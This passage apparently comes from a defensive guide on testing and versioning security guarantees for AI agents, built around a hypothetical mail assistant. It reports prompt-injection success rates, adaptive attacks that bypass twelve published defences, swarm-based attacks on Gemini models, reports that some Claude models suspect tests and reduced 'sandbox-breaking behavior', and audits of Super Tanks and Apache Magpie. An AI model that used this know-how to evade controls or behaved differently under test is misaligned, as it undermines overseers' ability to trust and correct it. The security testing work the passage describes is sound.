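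    run the case again
    FAIL if the router saw no connection to an unlisted host

install the release build
FAIL unless the harness can reach all four listed hosts
```

The last check catches a harness that passes every case because it can't connect to anything.

When the makers first run the test, the redirect case fails. Their host check approves the repository host, but the web library automatically follows the redirect and connects to the unlisted host. The guarantee is false for that build, even though the check worked as its author intended. The makers turn off automatic redirects and have the harness check each new address before connecting.

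The crash case tests whether the filter fails closed. Clyra AI's *Gait Threat Model* sets the same rule for a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. If the policy check ends in an error, the action does not run. Clyra AI also publishes four commands that let outsiders rerun its checks, but it doesn't match them to the eight threats in its table, so readers have to work out which failure each command would catch.

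One run per case is usually enough for ordinary code, but it may not be when the result depends on timing. The approval flaw that Khan found appears only when an agent starts two actions in the same step, so a tester has to create that situation deliberately.

The test covers only the routes its writers thought of and does not check what the assistant sends to listed hosts, so it cannot support the wide claim.

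### Repeated trials of a model

Testers learn little about a model from a single trial, so they run many and estimate how often attacks succeed. The best possible result is that no attack succeeds, and testers can then calculate the highest success rate still compatible with that result.

Suppose that each trial has the same chance *p* of a successful attack and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a success is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5% and solves for *p*:

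(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true failure rate were above the bound, a clean run of *n* tests would have had less than a 5% chance. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*.

| Trials without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
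| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

After 300 trials without a successful attack, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is still about 1%. At that rate, someone who sends 100 independent malicious emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials. A useful test therefore needs far more trials than an attacker is likely to make attempts, which is difficult when sending an email costs almost nothing.

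Testers also have to count every run of a test. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If a team repeats this 300-trial test 20 times, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one run with no failures, and could publish only that run.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent had a 0% success rate across 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the formula shows that the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. This is a very good result for a browser agent, but it doesn't establish that prompt injection is solved.

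### Injection results in system cards

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, which compares several companies' models on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises what OpenAI reported from its own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

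| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
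| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect injection | Each attempt counted separately | 3.77% |

The two results for GPT-5.6 Sol do not conflict. One is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, and the other is the share of individual attempts that succeeded in a different set of tests. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentage is not the probability of a breach in real use.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, though the benchmark belongs to another firm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection evaluation included.

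Results for different numbers of attempts can also show whether attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which attackers succeeded against the older Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would have risen to about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, so attackers succeed early in the easy ones and repeatedly fail in the hard ones. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate as if attempts were independent would therefore overstate the attacker's chances here.

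The same model had an injection rate of 0.5% per attempt in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The rate therefore depends on both the model and the set of attacks, and a maker who quotes a rate should name both.

An agent's resistance to attack also depends on the kind of task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The makers of a mail assistant therefore cannot use the coding result as evidence for their own guarantee just because their assistant also runs shell commands.

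Some developers publish too little detail for such comparisons. In 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 included injection results for different numbers of attempts, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included a single score, and Google's documents for Gemini 3.x included no injection evaluation.

### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound assumes that future attacks will be like those in the test. But an attacker who knows the defence can choose messages that the testers never tried and learn from each failure. Once a message works, they can send it to other users of the same version, with a much higher chance of success than the average attack in the test.

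In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get past a model's restrictions.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
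|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that relies on a secret | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
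| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together broke every scenario. A maker who runs only an automated tool could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

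These attackers had large computing budgets, and when they attacked the filters they could see how confident each filter was in its decision. A stranger sending email would usually have neither advantage, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often real attacks succeed. But they do show that none of the 12 defences could support a claim that an attacker *cannot* steer the model.

None of the 12 restricts which files or hosts an agent can reach, so the study is not evidence against sandboxes or allowlists, but these need hostile testing too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that people trusted defences that check an agent's actions outside the model too early, because researchers had tested them mainly against fixed sets of attacks. An adaptive attacker facing an allowlist would look for a forgotten route, such as the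 redirect, rather than more persuasive wording.

PIGuard's results vary widely with the attacker. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks on a small budget, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on one older model but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against it with heavier methods, although the test conditions also differed. Some of the ten defences in *AutoDojo* still protected against its attacks, especially those that restrict the system around the model.

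In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether these findings still hold for newer models, which resist injection much better than those of 2025. They report that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's human competition succeed against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. Each agent could make up to 20 attempts per scenario, for a total of up to 320.

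In each of the test's 100 scenarios, the attackers tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. The strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most capable model in the study. The table shows how many scenarios each target resisted.

| Target model | Resisted for 150 attempts | Resisted for all 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
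| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon with only a weaker attacker would have led to a different conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weaker attacker, failed in all 100 scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. Counting each scenario as one trial, the 3/*n* rule gives a highest plausible success rate of 3%, but only for this attacker. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34% within 320.

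The study probably overstates the danger to a finished product. The researchers switched off the Gemini defences that work outside the model, and their attackers received a score after every attempt. Kurakin and colleagues also chose harmless tool calls as the attackers' goals, to separate a model's resistance to injection from its knowledge of what is dangerous. A model that would log a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password. In a smaller experiment with Gemini 3.6 Flash and all its outside defences on, their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing public attack tool succeeded in 2.

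Trials of a model can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Running more trials does not fix this if they all look like tests.

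Model trials are still worth running because they can show that an update has made a model easier to attack. They also provide the figures for measured claims, which should state the number of attempts allowed.

### Testing one step of an attack at a time

An attack on an agent usually takes several steps, which security analysts draw as an attack tree. The top node is the attacker's goal, and the nodes below it are steps that could lead to it. *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations* (Schneider, 2026) proposes testing individual nodes instead of running every attack from beginning to end.

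The tester starts from an existing tree and picks the nodes where a failure would matter most. Controls that are the only barrier on a path, or that several paths share, are good candidates. The tester writes down what the control should do and what would count as a failure, then attacks the control directly, assuming the attacker has already got past everything before it. The tester records the result in the tree. If a control fails, the tester traces every path through it to see whether a later control would still stop the attack, then updates the risk assessment.

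Schneider's example is an assistant that reads email, retrieves documents and can send replies. A hostile message has to get through five controls before the assistant sends an attachment to a stranger. He would test three of them: the filter on untrusted content, a classifier that detects when the assistant has changed its goal, and the final combination of an allowlist and human approval. In his hypothetical results, the classifier misses 15% of attacks and the approval screen shows too little for a person to notice the problem. Either result might look tolerable alone, but together they give an attacker a workable way to obtain the attachment.

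Failure rates along a path can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If two filters each miss 15% of attacks, about 2% get past both when their failures are independent, but 15% do when the same messages fool both. Schneider warns that such shared failures are common in agents, so the tester should check whether the second control catches the attacks that the first one missed.

He also suggests labelling each node with the evidence behind it:

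- *assumed*: nobody has tested it;
- *design-reviewed*: someone has analysed the architecture;
- *lab-validated*: it passed a direct test under controlled conditions;
- *end-to-end validated*: it held in a test of the whole path;
- *regression-tested*: it has passed across several versions.

These labels would record whether anyone tested a claim, since provenance tags record only who stated it. The method is a practitioner's proposal, and Schneider illustrates it with invented numbers instead of results from a real product.

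The assistant's makers have already done a similar test with a script that attacks the allowlist directly and assumes that hostile mail has steered the model. This is efficient but skips the beginning of the attack path. Schneider recommends testing the most serious paths end to end as well, because direct tests can miss problems in how the parts fit together.

The makers follow this advice and find a gap in their test. An email can contain a link to an image on a stranger's server, and some mail software loads such images as soon as it opens the message. If the assistant's mail tool did this, it would connect to an unlisted host before the model read the message, and a test that starts with the model's output would not detect the connection. The makers add a fifth case, in which they send a real message with a linked image to a test mailbox and watch the router. To check the case, they switch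 image loading on, bypass the host check, and confirm that the connection appears at the router.

### The Super Tanks review

The number of tests a project passes is weak evidence for any particular guarantee. In June 2026, for example, the security firm 7ASecurity reviewed version 3.2 of Super Tanks, an open-source system that checks AI agents' actions before they reach tools. 7ASecurity's *Lightweight Threat Model* (2026) credits the project with "1398 tests reported as passing" and calls its architecture credible, but rates three of the seven threats it examines as high and the other four as medium.

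The test count shows that the maintainers have put real effort into automated checking. It doesn't show how many tests attempt a forbidden action, or whether those tests would fail if someone removed the control. A thousand tests of ordinary functions would raise the count without checking any defense against an attacker.

The high ratings do not contradict the tests. One high rating is for code that agents propose, which Super Tanks scans for dangerous patterns. The scanner could pass all its tests and still miss a pattern that nobody had included. Code that gets through the scanner and is approved runs with the full privileges of the installation, because there is no separate sandbox for each run. The other two high ratings are for prompt injection and for tool calls that bypass the central gateway.

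7ASecurity spent 1.35 person-days on the review. Its two auditors had access to the source code and documentation but did not attack a running copy, so the review is evidence about the design and does not show that Super Tanks can withstand an attack. Each of the three high ratings combines the auditors' estimate of a medium likelihood with a high impact, so the ratings are not proof of vulnerabilities.

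In one of the auditors' scenarios, the allowlist component fails and accidentally lets actions through. The auditors also list "fail-closed handling when the allowlist subsystem is unavailable" among the protections they identified. A test like the assistant's crash case could check whether the running software blocks actions when the allowlist is unavailable.

William Park, founder of the company behind Super Tanks, seems to understand these limits. In 7ASecurity's announcement, he treats the review as a guide to where the team should look next rather than as an endorsement. A short review can serve that purpose well, particularly for a project that could not afford a long one. The maintainers would still need to turn each guarantee they want to make into a test that can fail.

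### The assistant's test record

After fixing the redirect, the assistant's developers rerun all five cases on the new build. They also record the earlier failure to show reviewers that the test can find a real defect.

| Field | Narrow claim: no connection to an unlisted host | Wide claim: no private text sent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Direct request, redirect, subprocess, crashed filter and linked image, each repeated with the control off | None, because the limits on what the assistant sends to listed hosts do not exist yet |
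| Where the makers observe the result | The test network's router | Undecided, because the router cannot recognise private text inside an encrypted connection |
| Result | The redirect case failed on the first build. All five cases pass on the current one | No result |
| Evidence | Direct tests of the harness and sandbox, and one end-to-end test with real mail | Design only |

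## Deciding whether a guarantee may be frozen

The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant must now decide what they may promise about their build and whether they may ship it. A maker can often drop a promise and still release the software, provided they tell users the promise is gone.

### A procedure for each claim

For each claim, a reviewer takes the package that users will install and asks four questions:

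1. Does the claim name an attacker, the attacker's capabilities, an entry point and an outcome that a tester could observe?
2. Does every assumption have an owner who can make it true in ordinary use, and could one user satisfy all the assumptions at once?
3. Is the control in this package, switched on in the supported configuration, present on every path to the protected action, and out of the attacker's reach?
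4. Did the test pass on this package, and does it fail when someone switches the control off?

The reviewer answers the four questions using the package and the test results, not the documentation, and counts "probably" as a no. If all four answers are yes, the maker may freeze the claim. Otherwise, the maker has four options.

| Decision | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | The evidence supports part of it, such as some of the tools or one configuration |
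| Mark it experimental | The control is unfinished or nobody has tested it properly, but the maker intends to finish the work and wants reports of failures |
| Disclaim the property | There is no adequate control, and users might otherwise expect one |
| Hold the release | Users would face serious harm even if the maker withdrew the claim |

An experimental claim is an aim, so a failure provides useful information and doesn't break a promise. The maker should try narrowing a claim before disclaiming it, because a disclaimer gives up the whole property, including any part the software does protect.

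Apache Magpie's claim C-D6 is an example of narrowing. The project's principles require all released code to pass through a reviewed pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect before it is merged). But the main branch does not currently require anyone to approve a pull request, so the maintainers claim only that released code arrived through a pull request and passed the required checks.

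### Gaps that stop a release

To decide whether a gap should stop a release, the maker can imagine deleting the claim and telling users plainly that the protection doesn't exist. If users could then protect themselves or do without the feature, the maker can do this and still release. If users would still face serious harm that they can't reasonably avoid, the maker should hold the release.

| Gap | Effect |
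|---|---|
| The claim names no attacker or observable outcome | Removes the claim |
| No test would fail if the claim were false | Removes the claim |
| Users cannot meet an assumption in ordinary use | Removes the claim |
| Nobody knows which build the tests ran on | Removes every claim that depends on those tests |
| A known attack causes serious harm in the supported configuration, and users have no practical way to prevent it | Stops the release |
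| Users will update automatically and lose a protection they rely on | Stops the release until the maker restores it or users can choose |

A missing test is a good reason not to write "cannot" in a guarantee, but it should not normally stop a release. Most software ships with many untested properties, and a rule that blocked every such release would soon be ignored.

### Five entries from Apache Magpie

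The entries in Magpie's threat model rest on very different kinds of evidence. The decisions below come from applying the four questions from outside the project, not from a gate that Magpie's maintainers run. They concern the development commit named in the threat model, not the older release 0.1.0.

| Entry | Subject | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-E7 | Automated checks on the shipped sandbox settings | A check in continuous integration, which runs when someone proposes a change | Freeze with narrower wording |
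| C-D3 | An install pinned to a version tag stops if the tag has moved | For the framework itself, the agent follows written instructions | Mark the framework part experimental |
| C-D8 | Every caller that a skill names is declared in a policy | Human review | Keep as an aim |
| C-E9 | Magpie's tools send no telemetry | An advisory check of some tools | Mark experimental |
| R-I6 | A patch adapter must refuse any patch except the reviewed one | No implementation | Continue to withhold |

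C-E7 has the best evidence. Apache Magpie's *sandbox-lint* describes a program that compares the settings with a stored baseline and fails if they differ. It also enforces fixed rules, such as requiring the sandbox to be on and banning wildcards from the list of allowed hosts. It applies these rules to the baseline too, so a contributor cannot get around them by weakening both files together.

The check has also caught a real mismatch. Apache Magpie's *The GitHub Actions job "sandbox-lint" on*, an automated build notice, quotes a commit message explaining that the project had renamed a configuration folder but left the old name in two settings entries. The check kept failing while all the others passed. An unfinished rename caused the mismatch, not an attack, but the failure shows that the check detects a difference from the baseline.

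The wording of C-E7 still needs work. The maintainers claim that the settings "are checked", but define a violation as weakened settings being merged. These promises differ because weakened settings can pass Apache Magpie's check, which cannot recognise every permission that would let an agent run arbitrary code. The documentation therefore calls for human review of new permissions, but the main branch doesn't currently require an approving review. A contributor could add a dangerous permission to both the settings and the baseline, pass the check and merge the change alone.

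The evidence supports the claim that a pull request fails the check if it breaks one of the listed rules. Before freezing even this claim, a reviewer should open the workflow file, because Magpie's documents differ on when the check runs. According to the threat model, it runs on changes to the settings or to a local template that supplements them. The tool's documentation lists the settings, the baseline and the checking code as triggers, but not the template. The reviewer should also confirm that a failed check prevents the merge.

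C-D3 is meant to stop an attacker from moving a version tag to hostile code after a project has approved the original. It fails at the control because, when the framework itself is installed, only the agent compares the approved commit with the one the tag now points to. Running the installation many times would measure how often this check succeeds, but would not guarantee that it always does.

The repair looks small, since a program only has to compare two commit identifiers and stop if they differ. A tester could then move a tag and confirm that the installation stops, then remove the comparison and confirm that the installation goes ahead. C-D3 also covers third-party skill sources, and its wording implies that code enforces the check there. A reviewer should find and test that code before freezing that part of C-D3. Until the framework compares the commits automatically, users can compare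 them themselves or verify the signed source release, so the software can be released without the claim.

The same question applies to C-D2, under which an installation from a release archive stops if the archive's fingerprint doesn't match. The maintainers cite a document from the setup skill as their source. A reviewer would need to find out whether a program or the agent compares the fingerprints.

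C-D8 isn't really a security guarantee. A caller is the name under which a skill asks vetted-ops, the component that runs a fixed set of operations, to do something. If the policy omits that name, vetted-ops may refuse the request, which breaks a feature but gives an attacker nothing. The maintainers rate a violation as low severity and say elsewhere that the limits on each caller are not a security boundary. People check the declarations by reading them and have missed at least one omission. A script could compare the names in the skills with those in the policy, which would make C-D8 a useful quality rule.

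The automated telemetry check for C-E9 is only advisory unless someone runs it in strict mode. Apache Magpie's *skill-and-tool-validator* describes the same distinction in another of the project's checks, where advisory findings produce warnings but don't fail the run. The telemetry check also skips tools that implement a "contract", Magpie's term for a shared interface to a type of service. Apache Magpie's *Tools* lists 75 tools, 39 of which belong to contracts. If the check uses the same categories, it examines at most 36 tools and misses most of those that connect to outside services.

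Apache Magpie's principles contain a narrower promise that would be easier to test: a maintainer who installs the framework and never invokes a skill generates no outbound traffic. A tester could install the release on a clean machine and monitor its traffic at the router. Repeating the test with a copy modified to send one request would confirm that the monitoring can catch a violation. If the release passed, the maintainers could freeze the narrower promise while C-E9 remained experimental.

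Withholding R-I6 is right because the threat model describes both patch adapters as documentation only. The catalogue is consistent with this, since it labels them "Adapter / spec" instead of "Implemented". The label alone would not be enough evidence, because the Gmail adapter has the same label and includes a working program that creates drafts.

### Checking the disclaimers

A maker could pass the four questions by disclaiming everything, so disclaimers need their own check. When Apache Magpie's maintainers compared a draft of the threat model with past problems, they found three entries that would have led them to dismiss bugs they had fixed, and they narrowed all three. One had classed the framework's development tools as unsupported, so the maintainers would have dismissed a bug in which a test program followed links out of the sandbox.

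The project now applies the same check to every proposed change to its threat model. A change that would close a report the project once treated as a real defect cannot ship until someone narrows it. The check finds disclaimers that contradict past decisions, but not ones that are too broad in a way nobody has yet encountered.

### The assistant's final record

The broad claim that incoming mail cannot make the assistant send private text elsewhere fails both the control and test requirements. Hostile mail can still make the assistant leak a private file through a bug report in a public repository or through a mailbox search.

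Publishing a private file is serious, and a maintainer has no practical way to prevent it during normal use of the assistant. A disclaimer would not make that acceptable, so the makers hold the release. They change the harness so that it can save bug reports only to the private repository, whatever the model outputs.

A mailbox search reveals text only to the mail host, which already holds all the project's mail. This is still a leak, but the makers judge it much less harmful, and users who disagree can turn the search off. This removes the broad claim without stopping the release.

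Because the harness has changed, the makers rerun all five tests of the narrow claim on the new build, and all pass. They also run a script that tries to save a report to another repository. The harness blocks the attempt, but the same attempt succeeds on a copy of the harness without the restriction. The makers publish the restriction as experimental because they haven't yet examined every kind of request that the hosting site accepts.

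| Field | Final entry for the narrow claim |
|---|---|
| Decision | Frozen |
| Property (P) | Incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to connect to an unlisted host |
| Version (V) | Release 1.0, with the model, settings and tool versions that ship with it |
| Attackers (T) | Anyone who can send mail to the project. They can write any content, send any number of messages and make the model produce any output |
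| Entry point | Results of the mail tool, and saved copies of messages |
| Assumptions (A) | The operating system enforces the sandbox; the settings are those shipped; only entitled people can open the private repository; the provider's address leads to the provider |
| Control (C) | The sandbox blocks all network access, and the harness connects only to four listed hosts |
| If the control fails | The harness makes no connections |
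| Symptom of a violation | The assistant connects to any other host |
| Test | Direct request, redirect, subprocess, crashed filter and linked image, each repeated with the control off |
| Result | All five cases pass on the release build |
| Residual risk | An unknown flaw in the sandbox or operating system, or a route to the network that nobody has listed |

The wide claim becomes a disclaimed property: *The assistant does not guarantee that private text stays out of its requests to listed hosts. For example, a hostile email can make it include text from a private file in a mailbox search.* The makers place this next to the frozen claim so that nobody mistakes the allowlist for complete protection against leaks.

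### Who decides, and who may grant a waiver

Microsoft made this kind of decision a formal step in its Security Development Lifecycle, which became mandatory for most of its products in 2004. Before release, a security adviser carried out a final security review, examining the threat models, the results of security tools, the remaining bugs and any requests for exceptions. The product team was expected to have finished its security work before this review began.

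A product could pass, or pass with exceptions, in which case the team recorded the remaining problems and corrected them in a later release. If the adviser and the team couldn't agree, the adviser withheld approval. The team could not waive the requirements itself to make its deadline, so it had to meet them or ask senior executives to decide.

A waiver is a recorded decision to accept the risk of releasing a version despite an unmet requirement. It doesn't replace missing evidence, so if an executive decides to ship the assistant without testing its allowlist, the makers must remove the guarantee that depends on that test. Otherwise, they would be asking users to rely on something nobody had checked.

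A useful waiver lists the gap, the users at risk, any temporary protection, the person who accepted the risk and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, the exception can become the norm. The person who grants the waiver should be able to refuse it, so the developer who wrote the control and a manager whose bonus depends on the launch are both poor choices.

Magpie's suspension of required reviews works like a waiver. The maintainers say they suspended reviews because they are still working on the marketplace. They also describe the consequences, including a narrower version of the claim C-D6 and the remaining threat of an unreviewed change to the main branch. They list restoring the requirement as an open question but set no date. Because C-D6 is now narrower, it can be true of a release that contains unreviewed code and so violates the project's principles.

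Under those principles, any committer may block such a release, but the block has no effect unless the committer explains how the release violates a principle. A valid block lasts until the release complies, the project amends the principle, or the management committee decides whether the release violates it. An amendment needs a voting period of at least 72 hours, at least three votes in favour from committee members, and no valid veto. According to Apache Magpie's *SVN source-release runbook*, ordinary committers can upload release candidates, but only the management committee can write to the final release area.

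A three-person project can use a simpler process. The assistant's makers agree that someone who didn't write the control must approve each frozen claim, and that anyone can block a claim with a failing test. Two of them must sign any waiver, and it must expire no later than the next release.

### What independent review adds

People who build a control usually test it as they expect others to use it. An outsider can try configurations that never occurred to the builders. The security firm Periculo did this for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against policies. The firm found several ways a developer could install the toolkit without getting effective protection.

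If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action. A developer can also import the governance module into a program, forget to configure it and believe the program is governed. A test suite that always begins by loading a policy would miss both problems. Microsoft now documents them and recommends two commands, `agt doctor` and `agt audit`, for checking whether enforcement is working. Before release, a reviewer should run the same kind of check on a default installation.

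Magpie's maintainers require every pre-release audit to include a security review at the level of the parent foundation. An audit is due when a release raises the major version number or adds a skill that drafts changes for a person to approve. They also plan quarterly attack exercises but had scheduled none when they wrote their list of accepted risks.

An independent reviewer who has only a day should spend it testing the package rather than rereading the threat model. The reviewer can disprove a guarantee by rerunning one test with the control turned off, then looking for a path that the test misses. Rereading the threat model will mostly show whether it is consistent. The maker should publish what the reviewer examined and for how long, because a design review and an attack on the running software support different conclusions.

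### Gates on model behaviour

Some makers also decide whether to release an agent by measuring what its model does. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) propose choosing release metrics that suit the situation in which people will use the agent and that cover its process as well as the outcome. One process metric is how often the agent violates a constraint on the way to a correct answer. They compare their survey with seven earlier ones and credit none of those with guidance on release gates.

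Makers disagree about whether such measurements should block a release. NVIDIA's *tier1 validation* describes a tool for evaluating agent skills in three tiers. A skill must always pass static checks and, by default, a check for duplicates. Evaluation of an agent using the skill is advisory unless the developer chooses otherwise. The tool's defaults don't establish what NVIDIA requires of its own products.

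Apache Magpie's maintainers treat a skill without an evaluation as unreleased, and every release must include the test cases and the grading method. This principle sets no minimum score, so a skill could satisfy it with a poor result, although reviewers would be able to see that result.

Behavioural results can also be bad enough to hold a release. If internal tests show that an agent's model often acts outside what its users have authorised, deleting a promise from the threat model would not help, because the concern is the behaviour itself.

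The assistant's narrow guarantee instead assumes that an attacker can make the model produce any output. A less obedient model would therefore not by itself break the guarantee, but a more capable one might find a flaw in the sandbox that its predecessor missed. A maker needs one gate that tests the model's behaviour, to decide whether the model is fit to use, and another that tests the control, to decide what the maker can promise when the model misbehaves.

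A laboratory could also require a safety case before it continues training a new model. At that stage there is no product and there are no users. The developer cannot solve the problem by narrowing a claim or adding a disclaimer, because the possible harm comes from continuing the training. The decision is closer to holding a release, and the safety case has to cover the laboratory's own systems and staff.

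### Whether strict gates lead makers to claim less

Strict gates could put makers who publish their guarantees at a disadvantage. Magpie's maintainers publish 36 claims with their conditions and known weaknesses, which lets an outsider find four that fall short in some way. If a maker publishes no threat model, outsiders have no claims to check. If buyers see only the number of failed claims, the sensible commercial response is to promise nothing, and users would then know less than before.

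Removing an unsupported guarantee does not remove any protection. If Magpie's maintainers call C-D3 experimental, its agent can still compare the commits during an installation, and a user with a lot to lose knows to verify the commit separately. A maker can also use measured and experimental claims to describe useful but imperfect defences without presenting them as certain.

Closer scrutiny can lengthen a project's list of claimed properties, as it did for Magpie. The October 2026 draft had 31. When the maintainers compared the draft with their past problems, they found gaps, and in November they added five claims to fill them, including C-D8 and C-E9, bringing the total to 36. Two of the new claims still lack adequate tests.

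The reply is weaker where buyers never read threat models, because a maker can then stay silent without penalty, and the gate affects only those who were already trying to be honest. Large customers, foundations and app marketplaces could reduce the advantage of staying silent by asking every maker about the same few threats, such as hostile email that causes a leak, and requiring one of three answers: guaranteed, experimental or not provided. A maker could still answer "not provided" every time, but buyers would see that answer beside its competitors' answers.

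## What a frozen version covers and what reopens it

The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant have frozen one guarantee for release 1.0, that incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to connect to an unlisted host. Version binding determines whether this guarantee covers a copy installed six months later, because it fixes the exact code, model, configuration and tools to which a threat model applies.

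Tying a frozen threat model to a version number alone works poorly for an agent, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from outside its code. Two people who install release 1.0 a month apart can get different behaviour if the provider has updated the AI model in between.

### What the makers have to identify

Each item in the table can change while the version number on the download page stays the same. The examples are for the assistant.

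| Item | How a change could matter |
|---|---|
| Code commit | An edit to the host check lets redirects through again |
| Dependencies | A new web library opens connections in a way the harness does not check |
| Model version | The new model obeys hostile mail more often |
| System prompt (the developers' standing instructions) | A shorter prompt drops a warning about text from strangers |
| Tool definitions | A new parameter lets the model choose which repository receives a bug report |
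| Policy files | Somebody adds a fifth host to the list |
| Default configuration | New installations start with the sandbox off |
| Test results | The results come from a different build |

Published threat models differ in how closely they are tied to a specific version of the code. Apache Magpie's maintainers tie theirs to commit 7d31a723d on the main branch, so anyone can retrieve the exact code it describes. But this is a development commit, not a release, and marketplace users may already have a later one. The threat model is also still under revision, and the maintainers list three open questions about what they claim.

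Apache Groovy's maintainers tie their data file less tightly to specific versions. It applies to release lines such as `5.0.x`, including patch releases that nobody has written yet. Users therefore remain covered when they install a routine security fix, but the maintainers are making promises about future code, so they need fresh evidence for every release in the line. Although the file specifies the versions it covers, its status is still "draft-for-pmc-review", meaning that the project's management committee has yet to approve it.

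### Hashes, signed tags and a manifest

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The common function SHA-256 produces a string of 64 hexadecimal digits. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a user's copy has the same hash as the makers' copy, the two files are identical.

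Git, the version-control system, identifies each commit by a hash of its files and history. People usually refer to a release by a tag such as `v1.0`, but anyone with sufficient access to the repository can move a tag to another commit. A maintainer can sign the tag with a private key, which ties the name to one commit and lets anyone with the matching public key detect a forgery. The maintainer can still sign a second `v1.0` later, so a careful user also records the commit hash.

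A manifest ties all the pieces together in one signed file. The assistant's manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```
release            assistant 1.0
source             commit 4f1c92e…, signed tag v1.0
package            sha256 9b27d0…
dependencies       lock file, sha256 c8035a…
system prompt      sha256 17ee4b…
tool definitions   sha256 a0629f…
policy files       sha256 5d91c3…
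default settings   sha256 e47b08…
threat model       sha256 30fa6c…
test results       sha256 8c5512…, run on package 9b27d0…
model              "example-model-2026-10-01", no hash available
```

The lock file lists the exact version of every library in the build. The manifest's line for the test results repeats the package's hash, so a reviewer can check that the tested package is the one that shipped. The manifest must be kept outside the package because a file cannot contain its own hash. For the same reason, the threat model refers to the release by name, and the manifest records the threat model's hash.

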